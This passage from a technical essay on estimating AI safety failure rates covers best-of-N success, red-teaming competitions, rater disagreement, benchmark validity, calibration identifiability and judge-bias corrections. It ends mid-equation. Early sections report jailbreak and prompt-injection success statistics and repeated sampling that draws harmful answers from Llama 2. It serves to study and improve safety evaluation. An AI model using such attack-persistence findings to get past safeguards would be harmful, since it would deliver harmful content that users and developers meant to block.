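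*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a similar competition with 464 participants, 272,000 attempts, 41 scenarios and 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and no model resisted every attack. Each model faced about 21,000 attempts on average, so even a 0.5% success rate would mean about 100 successful attacks.

If each attempt on a goal has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

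$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Two systems can have the same average success rate per attempt but differ widely in how many goals succeed after repeated attempts. Suppose that on one system every goal has a 2% chance per attempt. Fifty attempts at each goal will then succeed on about 64% of goals. On the other system, a tenth of the goals have a 20% chance and the rest have none. The average is still 2%, but 50 attempts at each goal succeed on only 10% of goals, and further attempts achieve almost nothing.

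Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of $p$ across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, $a$ and $b$, give an average chance of $a/(a+b)$. For large $N$, the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds is approximately

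$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 4.9$, the average is again 2%, but most goals have a chance very close to zero. Fifty attempts succeed on about 22% of goals. Reaching 64% would take about 110,000 attempts per goal.

The spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* samples 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts at each of 49 sampling settings, which control how random a model's output is. At nearly every setting, about 20% of individual responses succeeded. But as the output became more random, more prompts succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Many prompts had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try becomes a much larger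 chance over 49 tries.

Changing the response budget can reverse a comparison between attack methods. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on the same 50 goals and the same model. The first method led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses per goal and the second was allowed only one. It trailed by 50 points when both were allowed at most five. The researchers also changed how the first method organised its search, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

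In another test, they sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests with no attack. A language-model judge found no harmful compliance when the model answered each request once, but found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests when it answered each 100 times. Some of those verdicts may be false alarms, because the responses included incoherent and unrelated text.

The formula is less reliable for human attackers, who learn from their failures and eventually give up. In Mulla and colleagues' data, 1.97% of attempts and 48.79% of user-challenge pairs succeeded. The average pair had about 32 attempts, for which the formula predicts 47%. The close match is almost certainly luck, because success rates per attempt ranged from 0.03% on the hardest challenge to 28.14% on the easiest, and one user made 37,698 of the attempts.

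The results also depend on who the attackers are. In the same data, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, so a randomly chosen user's success rate is a very different target from a skilled user's. A developer worried about determined criminals would presumably want the skilled user's rate.

A usable definition of $T$ would be, for example, the share of a stated list of goals that at least one of five experienced red teamers achieves within 50 attempts each. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds that organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and threat models (assumptions about who is attacking and what they can do). It recommends reporting results at budgets chosen in advance. It also helps to log every attempt, because an analyst can then recompute the human rate at whatever budget the automated test used, which isn't possible from a final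 percentage alone.

### What a human label measures

Both $H$ and $T$ rely on human raters, who often disagree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons for this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Raters may interpret the instructions differently, and would still do so if asked again. They may lose concentration and give an answer they would reject on reflection. Or they may think "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable, but the form allows only one answer.

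Suppose 35% of raters call a response unsafe on a yes-or-no form. Perhaps 35% are sure it is unsafe and 65% are sure it is safe. Or perhaps 20% are sure it is unsafe, 50% are sure it is safe, and the other 30% would accept either answer and split evenly. The totals are the same in both cases, however many raters fill in the form. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes careless mistakes, forced choices reveal raters' real views only when the form has an option for every combination of answers that a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no form, adding a "could be either" option would be enough.

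Raters' careless mistakes belong in the noise term $e$. They average out over many labels if raters overlook harm as often as they imagine it, but if tired raters overlook it more often, the labels are biased.

Lasting disagreement among raters is different, because testers have to decide how to turn it into a target. Suppose 40% of raters would call each response in a set unsafe. The average share of unsafe votes is 40%, but the unsafe rate is zero if a response counts as unsafe only when most raters say so. Both figures describe the same opinions, and more labels can't show which one testers should use. Once they have chosen a rule and a population of raters, the random variation from which raters happened to see a response does belong in $e$.

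An ambiguous rubric also makes the target unclear. *Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines ten prompts from an earlier study of whether models would help with political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbids. It concludes that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven are borderline. A system that complied with all ten would therefore have a violation rate anywhere from 10% to 80%, depending on how one reads the policy. If the raters in a human exercise and the raters who checked the judge read the policy differently, that difference will affect $T - H$ and look like a difference between attackers.

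Guerdan and colleagues also simulated how these problems affect the choice of a judge. Decisions based on a single rating per item differed from those of the whole rater population on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied.

They then compared five judges on a public dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method is to pick the judge that agrees most often with the majority label. It chose a judge that matched the population's decisions on 55% of comments, while another judge matched 84%. The paper's headline figure of 34% worse performance comes from this gap. However, the figure depends on assuming that 30% of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", which the dataset doesn't record. When the researchers assumed 20% or less,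 the usual method picked the best judge.

### Benchmark scores as proxies for whole exercises

A benchmark is the cheapest proxy but leaves out the most. Its prompts are usually fixed, whereas real attackers keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to the target. NIST recommends human red-teaming competitions to address this gap. An analyst might hope to run a few such competitions, regress the human results on benchmark scores, and use the fitted line to predict $T$ for every other model.

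Each model supplies only one data point for comparing benchmark scores with human results. The two large competitions described above covered 22 and 13 models. With 13 models, an observed correlation of $r = 0.7$ would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.90. Even if the true correlation were 0.7, the typical prediction error would be 71% of the spread in the human results. Models from the same developer also tend to have similar weaknesses, so 13 models amount to fewer than 13 independent points.

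Many benchmark scores are also bunched near the maximum. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed six safety benchmarks, each with results for 29 to 82 models. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts. Differences between such models depend on very few responses. A model that scores 99.9% has one unsafe response in 1,000, and if the judge wrongly marked one more response as unsafe, the estimated log-odds of an unsafe response would rise by about 0.7.

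Spagliardi and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each prompt is and how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. With it, they distinguished among the 67 models and reproduced most benchmarks' rankings from a fifth of the prompts or fewer. This makes the proxy less work to run but doesn't bring it any closer to $T$, because they compared the shorter tests with the full benchmarks and not with human red-team results.

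A benchmark may not even rank models the same way as a fresh test of the same kind. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used a language model to write harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents, then compared 24 models' rankings on those prompts with their rankings on an existing collection of nine safety tests. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was −0.016, so the old ranking predicted the new one no better than a random ranking would. The models' scores spanned 14.1 percentage points on the old collection and 47.7 on the new prompts.

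The researchers trace this to averaging. Seven of the nine old tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. The seven refusal tests on their own gave $\tau = 0.670$, so about 83% of pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The two language tests were negatively correlated with the new ranking and cancelled out the agreement. This is a reason to enter the component scores in a Kennedy–O'Hagan model as separate proxies, each with its own $\rho$. But every extra proxy adds parameters, and there are few AI models to estimate them from.

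The result calls for some caution. Deniz and colleagues deliberately favoured new prompts on which models disagree, which partly explains the wider spread of scores. They also checked a second benchmark collection, HELM Safety, on ten models, where the overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better ($\tau = 0.600$) than the refusal tests alone did (0.511). Two people reviewed 200 of the new safety items, which supports the items' validity, but automated judges scored the models' responses. The study therefore compares two proxies, and either could differ greatly from what human attackers would find.

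Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, consider a user who has no labelled benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing between two models. In their tool, one language model plays a user in a set of scenarios, the tested model replies, and a judge grades the conversation. They checked whether the scores separated ordinary models from copies with the refusal behaviour removed. In the configurations they considered reliable, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than a run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time. Ten repetitions stabilised the scores to within about one point out of 100.

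These checks show that the scores respond to a large difference in safety. Two models an agency might realistically choose between would differ much less than a model and its copy with refusals removed. Gautam and colleagues say they have not shown that the scores reflect safety in real public services.

They also measured how much each part of the set-up contributed to the variation in scores. With small and medium-sized models in all three roles, the tested model accounted for 0.52, the simulated user for 0.28 and the judge for 0.25, on a measure whose parts can add up to more than 1. When they added a much stronger model as a possible simulated user and judge, the figures became 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18. Much of the disagreement between judges seemed to be about overall harshness, which largely cancels when comparing two tested models, but disagreement between simulated users did not cancel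 in the same way. Changing the automated attacker can therefore alter $H$ by a different amount for each tested model, so an estimate of $T - H$ made with one attacker can't simply be reused with another.

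## When the data can identify the discrepancy

In the ball-drop experiment, almost any strength of gravity could fit the measured fall times if the discrepancy changed to match. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would reveal its value. Gravity was not identifiable in that experiment, because dropping more balls from the same heights would not have revealed its value. Whether a judge's error is identifiable depends on which responses people label and on what the testers are willing to assume.

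### Why the data fix only a sum

Wong, Storlie and Lee (2014), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, prove the point in two lines. Let $\zeta(x)$ be reality and $\eta(x,\theta)$ the simulator's output. Take any two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and let $\delta_1(x)$ and $\delta_2(x)$ be whatever one must add to the simulator's output at each setting to reach reality. Then

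$$\eta(x,\theta_1) + \delta_1(x) = \zeta(x) = \eta(x,\theta_2) + \delta_2(x).$$

Every possible observation has the same probability under both pairs, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A Bayesian analysis still produces a posterior for $\theta$, because the prior makes some discrepancies more plausible than others, usually the small and smooth ones. But Collins and colleagues point out that the discrepancy's prior can keep influencing the posterior for $\theta$ however much data one collects.

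The discrepancy's variance and lengthscale can also be hard to estimate separately. In one test, *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) supplied the discrepancy's true values and still found that quite different combinations of the two fitted about equally well. This matters for safety evaluation because the lengthscale controls how far a correction extends from labelled conditions to unlabelled ones.

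### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, studied the problem with an invented machine that turns effort $x$ into work. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, presents the main results. In reality the machine's output is

$$\zeta(x) = \frac{0.65x}{1+0.05x}.$$

At very low effort, each unit of effort yields 0.65 units of work. At higher effort the yield falls because of friction and other losses. The simulator leaves out these losses and predicts $\beta x$ units of work from $x$ units of effort. Here $\beta$ is a physical parameter, the machine's efficiency before losses set in, and its true value is 0.65.

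Suppose an analyst fits $\beta x$ by least squares, with no discrepancy term. With unlimited observations spread evenly over a range of $x$, the estimate converges to

$$\beta_\infty = \frac{\int x\,\zeta(x)\,dx}{\int x^2\,dx},$$

where both integrals run over that range. O'Hagan's estimates for three ranges are below, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Range of $x$ | 11 observations | 91 observations | Unlimited |
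|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

None of the limits equals the true value of 0.65, and they differ because the losses take a larger share at high effort. More data only make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. With 91 observations between 2 and 6, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true value.

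Predictions are also wrong in O'Hagan's other example, in which an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium does. The object's temperature peaks at 12.2, but a simulator fitted to 91 observations from the early heating alone predicted a peak of 19.4, with a standard deviation of only 1.55.

Adding a Gaussian process discrepancy to the simple machine's model fixes part of this. With observations between 0 and 4, the posterior for $\beta$ becomes much wider and no longer converges on a wrong value as data accumulate, but in O'Hagan's results it still misses 0.65. Predictions at $x = 1.5$, inside the observed range, are good and improve with more data. The prediction at $x = 6$ is acceptable but doesn't improve with more data from below 4. Predictions get worse further out, where no observation informs the discrepancy and the model reverts to its fitted straight line.

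Knowing the true $\beta$ would not be enough to extrapolate either. At $x = 20$, the real output is 6.5. A line with slope 0.565 predicts 11.3, and a line with the correct slope of 0.65 does worse, predicting 13. The analyst would also have to know how the losses grow beyond the range of the data. Testers face the same problem in a hazard category with no human labels, however well they understand their judge in other categories.

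### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to tell the model something about the discrepancy. An engineer would know that the machine's losses are negligible at very low effort and grow from there, so O'Hagan requires that $\delta(0) = 0$ and $\delta'(0) = 0$, and that $\delta$ is falling at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. The condition on the slope at zero is enough to identify $\beta$. Differentiating $\zeta(x) = \beta x + \delta(x)$ at zero gives

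$$\beta = \zeta'(0) - \delta'(0) = \zeta'(0),$$

and enough observations near zero reveal the slope of reality there. The data cannot check the condition, though. It comes from knowing about friction. Testers might similarly assume that a judge never misreads a one-line refusal, which is plausible, but says little about its errors on longer responses.

Fixing only the average discrepancy looks like a weaker constraint. In *Physical Parameter Calibration*, Li and Xiong (2022) split the total discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part that comes from using the wrong value. They prove that the parameter is identifiable if the analyst specifies the average of the first part in advance and a wrong value would shift the average output. If the average of the first part is unknown, the parameter is not identifiable. They set this average to zero by default, but in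 a falling-ball example they chose a positive number to allow for air resistance, and a different number would have given a different estimate of gravity.

The model in Li and Xiong (2026), *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, adds a curvature term and still requires averages to be fixed in advance. It accurately predicted how mirrors used in chip-making respond to temperatures far above those in its training data, so a suitable constraint can make extrapolation work. For a judge, however, setting the average discrepancy to zero would mean assuming that its overall failure rate is already right, and testers usually want to find out whether it is.

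Tuo and Wu (2015), in *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models*, instead change the definition of $\theta$. They define the true value as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \int \bigl(\zeta(x) - \eta(x,\theta)\bigr)^2 dx.$$

This value is identifiable as long as the minimum is unique. For the simple machine observed between 0.1 and 4, it is 0.565, which is wrong as a measure of efficiency but correct under this definition. This definition doesn't help someone who wants to know the efficiency, but it suits a tuning parameter such as a judge's threshold, which has no true value beyond the one that works best.

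The best-fitting value depends on how the inputs are weighted. Wong and colleagues weight the squared error by the distribution of $x$ in the sample, so a judge's threshold fitted mostly to plain requests may differ from one fitted mostly to ciphers. They choose $\theta$ by least squares, then fit any flexible curve to the residuals. The standard Kennedy–O'Hagan fit generally gives a different value. Tuo and Wu prove that a simplified version, with a known simulator and no measurement noise, does not converge to $\theta^*$. Xie and Xu (2018), in *Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models*, explain that it converges to the value whose discrepancy is smallest on a different measure, which depends on the Gaussian process's covariance function. With the usual covariance functions, that measure penalises the discrepancy's roughness as well as its size.

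One can also build the best-fitting definition into the prior. At the minimum, the derivative of the integral with respect to $\theta$ is zero, so

$$\int \delta(x)\,\frac{\partial \eta(x,\theta)}{\partial \theta}\,dx = 0.$$

Matthew Plumlee's orthogonal Gaussian process allows only discrepancies that satisfy this condition. For the simple machine, the condition is $\int x\,\delta(x)\,dx = 0$. A change in $\beta$ adds a straight line through zero to the simulator's output, and the condition stops the discrepancy from including that line. Xie and Xu estimate the same $\theta$ with a different method. They model the real process itself as a Gaussian process, draw many curves from its posterior, and find the best-fitting $\theta$ for each curve, which gives both an estimate of $\theta$ and a range of uncertainty.

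According to *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026), the standard formulation confounds the prior on the discrepancy with the posterior for the parameters, which makes it hard to tell how well the simulator predicts on its own. Testers face the same difficulty when they want to know how good a judge is before any correction. Orthogonality helps, but it does not recover a physical parameter. For the simple machine, it returns the estimate to 0.565.

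Analysts can also measure several outputs that depend on the same parameter, which *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists among the ways to separate parameters from discrepancy. Suppose the heat given off by the machine also depends on $\beta$. If each output has its own unrestricted discrepancy, Wong and colleagues' proof applies to both, and measuring the second does not help identify $\beta$. It helps only if the prior restricts both discrepancies, so that a wrong $\beta$ would require both to be implausible. Likewise, testers who run a judge in six languages learn little about its threshold unless they can limit how much its other errors vary between languages.

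### When only prediction matters

Often the analyst doesn't need to separate the simulator from the discrepancy, because their sum is reality, which is both what the analyst observes and what the model has to predict. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, prove that the model's predictions converge to reality within the observed range, for a known simulator and a widely used family of covariance functions. Roughly, whatever value of $\theta$ the fit gives, the observations measure how far the simulator is from reality at each observed point, and as these points fill the range, the gaps left to interpolate shrink.

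Suppose a judge scores each response and flags those above a threshold. On fraud prompts, it flags 30% with a threshold of 0.5 and 20% with a threshold of 0.7, while people call 16% unsafe. The discrepancy is −14 percentage points with the lower threshold and −4 with the higher one, so the corrected rate is 16% either way. The testers can use either threshold as long as they apply the matching correction.

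The choice starts to matter where there are no labels. Say the judge flags 25% of responses about self-harm at the lower threshold and 21% at the higher one. If the testers carry over the fraud corrections, they get 11% or 17%, and the fraud labels give no reason to prefer either figure. The split also matters when describing the judge itself, for example as 14 points too strict.

### Judges that compare two answers

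Confounding is a bigger problem when the target is only one part of the sum. Many LLM judges compare two answers and pick the better one, and they tend to favour long or elaborate answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the judge's own verdicts contain no information about how much of this bias to subtract, although some analysts try to estimate it from them.

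Let answer $i$ have quality $u_i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse. When the judge sees answer $i$ before answer $j$, the log-odds that it prefers $i$ are

$$u_i - u_j + w(v_i - v_j) + \kappa,$$

where $w$ is the judge's bias towards elaboration and $\kappa$ its bias towards the answer in first place. Now add any number $t$ to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract $t$ from $w$:

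$$(u_i + t v_i) - (u_j + t v_j) + (w - t)(v_i - v_j) + \kappa = u_i - u_j + w(v_i - v_j) + \kappa.$$

Every probability stays the same. The verdicts can determine an answer's apparent quality, $u_i + w v_i$, up to a constant shared by all answers, but not how much of that quality is real. The position bias $\kappa$ is identifiable because the judge can be given the same pair in both orders.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 pools of answers, using four open-weight judges. They varied $w$ over a range two units wide, refitted the qualities for each value, and recorded how much the best log-likelihood changed. The change was 0.0000 in every pool, including the largest, which had 6,320 comparisons each, 26 times as many as the smallest. The algebra guarantees this result, so 48 pools are not much stronger evidence than one would be, but they do illustrate that paying for more verdicts does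 not help measure the bias.

Fitting software returns an estimate of $w$ anyway, but the estimate depends on the prior. With the usual priors, the fit treats quality as unrelated to elaboration and attributes to judge bias any part of apparent quality that rises with elaboration. This is sometimes right, as in the pools of 30 factual answers that Xu and colleagues built, in which elaboration was unrelated to accuracy. For five cheap but competent judges, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that the ranking found by between 0.20 and 0.32. On a collection of summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries tended to be better, the same kind of correction lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction started to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

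Safety data probably resemble the summaries more than the factual answers. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are usually more dangerous than vague ones, so a severity judge's higher scores for long answers may be partly correct. Correcting the scores for length could remove real differences in severity.

### Anchor labels and paired renderings

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions, both of which use information from outside the verdicts. In one, the analyst uses a small set of trusted comparisons, called anchors, and applies the bias correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. The researchers tested this rule on 60 pools with 100 anchor sets per pool, giving 6,000 decisions for each number of anchors. With five anchors, this rule led to a harmful correction twice. With ten or more, it never did. Repeated draws from one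 pool are not independent, so they count the result for ten or more anchors as no failures in 60 pools, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

The test was much worse at approving helpful corrections, approving 22% of them with five anchors and 59% with 40. With 40 anchors, the rankings found on average 76% of the best answers, compared with 85% when the correction was always on. Forty anchors are about 9% of the pairs in a pool of 30 answers, and cost about $0.14 if a stronger judge supplies them, ten times as much as running the cheap judge. Human anchors would cost far more, but a stronger judge may share the bias that the anchors are meant to expose. The test also determines only whether to use the correction, and the prior still sets its size.

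The other way to identify $w$ is to show the judge a terse version and an elaborated version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality, so $u$ cancels when the judge compares them. The log-odds are $w + \kappa$ with the elaborated version first and $-w + \kappa$ with the terse version first, so half the difference is $w$.

This design makes the bias identifiable from the verdicts alone. Over the same range of $w$, the log-likelihood now varied by 10.8 with eight pieces of content and by 172.7 with 40. A drop of about 2 is normally enough to put a value outside a 95% interval, so even eight pieces of content were informative. With 40 pieces of content, a weak prior on quality still moved the estimate of $w$ by 0.09 on average from the value that best fitted the data, and a strong one moved it by 0.66. This is ordinary shrinkage, which the analyst can reduce by weakening the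 prior or collecting more data.

The design assumes that the two versions are equally good or equally harmful. That is reasonable when testers add a paragraph to a refusal explaining why the request is dangerous, then see whether the judge's verdict changes. It is harder to lengthen a harmful answer without making it more useful to an attacker, and people would have to check that the rewriting hadn't done so. The design also measures only the bias related to the feature that the rewriting changes. Comparing short and long answers, for example, won't show how the judge treats ciphers.

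### What safety labels can identify

A judge that labels single responses as safe or unsafe has a similar problem. Its flag rate, $q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$, gives one equation with three unknowns: the true unsafe rate $p$, the sensitivity $s$ and the specificity $c$. If a judge flags 20% of responses, it could be perfect, with 20% of responses unsafe; it could have a specificity of 80%, with no unsafe responses; or it could catch half of the unsafe responses with no false alarms, with 40% of responses unsafe. Scoring more responses would measure $q$ more precisely but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

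Paired labels on randomly chosen responses identify the discrepancy, as long as the human labels are correct. The shares of responses in the four cells of the confusion matrix determine $p$, $s$ and $c$, and therefore the mean discrepancy, which is $p - q$ on the percentage scale.

The result applies only to the population from which the testers drew the responses. A random sample from a whole benchmark identifies the average discrepancy for that benchmark's mix of hazards and attacks. It identifies the discrepancy for Chinese fraud prompts only if it includes such prompts, and it cannot identify the discrepancy for an attack that the benchmark left out.

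Testers can sample some responses more heavily than others, as long as they know each response's chance of selection and every response in the population has a nonzero chance. For example, they may want to take half their labels from cipher attacks that make up only 5% of the benchmark, because they expect more errors there. They can then weight each label by the inverse of its response's chance of selection.

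### Labelling only what the judge flags

Checking only flagged responses breaks that last condition. It is tempting, because most failures should be among them and human time is scarce, and the March 2026 audit of jailbreak judges collected its labels this way. Labels on flagged responses identify the judge's precision, the share of its unsafe verdicts that people confirm. They give no information about $m$, the share of unsafe responses among those it cleared. The true rate is

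$$p = q \times \text{precision} + (1-q)\,m.$$

Suppose the judge flags 20% of responses and people confirm 60% of those as unsafe. Then 12% are confirmed failures, and the true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if every cleared response is safe, to 92%, if none are. The flag rate of 20% is too high if fewer than 10% of the cleared responses are unsafe and too low if more are, so the labels don't identify even the sign of the discrepancy. Rejecting 92% as implausible requires information from outside the labels.

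Testers can deal with this by modelling the selection. If the judge gives scores, they can fit a curve for how the chance of a human "unsafe" verdict falls as the score falls, and extend it below the threshold. This is extrapolation, like predicting the simple machine at $x = 6$ from data below 4. It will fail if, for example, the judge gives its lowest scores to harmful answers in a cipher it can't read. Labelling a random sample of cleared responses is more reliable because it requires no assumption about the shape of a curve. If people label 100 of them and find two unsafe, the estimate of $m$ is 2% and the estimated true rate is 13.6%.

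Selection is harder to model when it depends on how harmful a response is. Users may be more likely to report the worst responses, and reviewers may forward only the cases that worry them. The analyst then needs to know how the chance of a report rises with severity, and can't estimate that from the reported cases alone.

### When human raters also make mistakes

Human errors add more unknowns and matter most when failures are rare. If 2% of responses are truly unsafe and raters have 95% sensitivity and specificity, they will label $0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 98\% = 6.8\%$ unsafe. An analyst who treats those labels as correct will report more than three times the real rate, and collecting more labels from the same raters won't correct the overestimate.

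How serious this is depends on the target. If testers define it as the majority verdict of a population of raters, they can have several raters label the same responses and estimate how often one rater departs from the majority. If the target is whether the instructions in a response would work, all the raters may be wrong together, and repeated ratings will not reveal the error.

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) gives conditions under which the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated without a perfect test to check them against. In safety evaluation, the tests would be the judge and a human rater. The five unknowns are each test's sensitivity and specificity and the share of responses that are unsafe. The confusion matrix of their verdicts has four cells whose shares add up to 1, so it supplies only three independent numbers.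 Adding a second population of responses with a different unsafe rate supplies three more numbers but only one more unknown, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations.

| Data | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, one population | 3 | 1 |
| Judge and error-free human labels, one population | 3 | 3 |
| Judge and fallible rater, one population | 5 | 3 |
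| Judge and fallible rater, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Judge and two fallible raters, one population | 7 | 7 |

Hui and Walter also assume that the tests' errors are independent once the truth is known. Among truly safe responses, for example, a rater must be no more likely to raise a false alarm when the judge does. Any agreement beyond chance then comes from the truth. Write $Y_J$ and $Y_H$ for the sensitivity plus specificity minus one of the judge and the human rater. In population $k$, with unsafe rate $p_k$, the covariance between their verdicts is

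$$P(\text{both unsafe}) - P(\text{judge unsafe})\,P(\text{rater unsafe}) = p_k(1-p_k)\,Y_J Y_H.$$

The judge's flag rate changes by $(p_2-p_1)Y_J$ between the two populations, and the rater's changes by $(p_2-p_1)Y_H$. Dividing each covariance by the product of these two changes cancels $Y_J$ and $Y_H$ and leaves two equations for $p_1$ and $p_2$.

Suppose the judge flags 27% of responses in one population and 48% in the other, the rater calls 13% and 37% unsafe, and both say "unsafe" for 8.55% and 31.2%. The covariances are 0.0504 and 0.1344, and the product of the changes is $0.21 \times 0.24 = 0.0504$. The equations are therefore

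$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 1, \qquad \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = 2.67.$$

The solution is $p_1 = 10\%$ and $p_2 = 40\%$. The rater's figure was three points too high in one population and three points too low in the other. A mirror-image solution, 90% and 60%, fits equally well, but it requires both tests to be wrong more often than chance, so the analyst can rule it out.

The independence assumption is hard to defend for safety labels. A judge and a rushed rater may both overlook harm in a polite, indirect answer, and both may mark confident but useless instructions as dangerous. In an extreme case, they raise false alarms on exactly the same 10% of safe responses and make no other errors. With true unsafe rates of 10% and 40%, both report 19% and 46%, and they never disagree. Hui and Walter's method then estimates that neither makes any errors and that the true rates are 19%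 and 46%.

The assumption that error rates are equal in both populations is also doubtful. Two tested models with very different unsafe rates may also have different error rates. In the international joint test, the AI agents' error patterns differed so much that the judge needed corrections in opposite directions. Two random halves of one model's responses would have equal error rates, but their unsafe rates would also be equal, so the second population would add no information.

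With six equations and six unknowns, the data can't test either assumption. A third population would supply nine numbers for seven unknowns, so a poor fit could show that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Errors shared by the judge and the rater could still go unnoticed, as they would in the extreme case above. To find those errors, testers need labels whose errors have different causes, such as labels from a chemist who checks whether the instructions in a random sample of responses would work.

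## Correcting an overall failure rate with a small human-labelled sample

Testers often want a single number, such as the share of a system's responses on one benchmark that people would call unsafe. For that they need only the average discrepancy between the automated and human labels, which they can estimate from a random sample of paired labels without a Gaussian process.

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 responses and flags 20% of them. People label another 300 responses, drawn at random from the same tests, and the judge scores those as well:

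| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 238 | 42 | 280 |
| People: unsafe | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 240 | 60 | 300 |

The judge's sensitivity is 18/20 = 0.90 and its specificity is 238/280 = 0.85.

### Adding the average difference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. For labelled response $i$, let $h_i$ be 1 if people call it unsafe and 0 if they call it safe, and let $j_i$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. If $\hat q$ is the judge's flag rate on the large set and $n$ is the number of labelled responses, the corrected rate is

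$$\hat p = \hat q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - j_i).$$

In the example, people call 20 of the 300 responses unsafe and the judge flags 60, so the mean difference is −13.3 percentage points and the corrected rate is 20% − 13.3% = 6.7%. The method works for any pattern of judge errors because, on average, the first term equals the judge's true flag rate $q$ and the second equals $p - q$, so their sum is $p$.

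The human labels alone would also have given 20/300 = 6.7%. The 10,000 extra verdicts change this estimate only if the judge's flag rate differs between the large set and the labelled sample. If the judge flagged 18% of the large set instead of 20%, the formula would give 4.7%, because it assumes that two points fewer flags mean two points fewer failures. A gap of that size is unremarkable, since a flag rate measured on 300 responses has a standard error of 2.3 points.

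That is too large a change. People call 30% of the flagged responses unsafe and 0.8% of the cleared ones, so moving 2% of responses from flagged to cleared should remove only about 0.6 points of failures. A later version, PPI++, therefore includes a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar h + \lambda(\hat q - \bar j),$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ are the human and judge unsafe rates on the labelled sample. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. With $N$ judge-only responses, the most precise choice is $N/(N+n)$ times the difference between 30% and 0.8%, or 0.28 here. The estimate is then 6.1%.

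### Inverting the judge's error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a different correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It solves the earlier equation for the judge's flag rate, $q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$, for the true rate $p$:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.75} = 6.7\%.$$

The judge flags 20 of every 100 responses, of which about 14 are false alarms and 6 are real failures. It misses another 0.7 failures per 100 responses.

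Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference agree here because both use the same 300 labels and the judge's flag rate is the same in the labelled sample and the large set. If the judge instead flags 18% of the large set, Rogan–Gladen gives a failure rate of 4.0%. It assumes the false-alarm rate is fixed at 15%, so the whole fall in flags must come from a lower rate of real failures.

### Maximum likelihood with bounds

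Maximum likelihood chooses the values of $p$, $s$ and $c$ that make all the data most probable. If the judge flags $N_1$ of the judge-only responses and clears $N_0$, the log-likelihood is

$$\begin{aligned}
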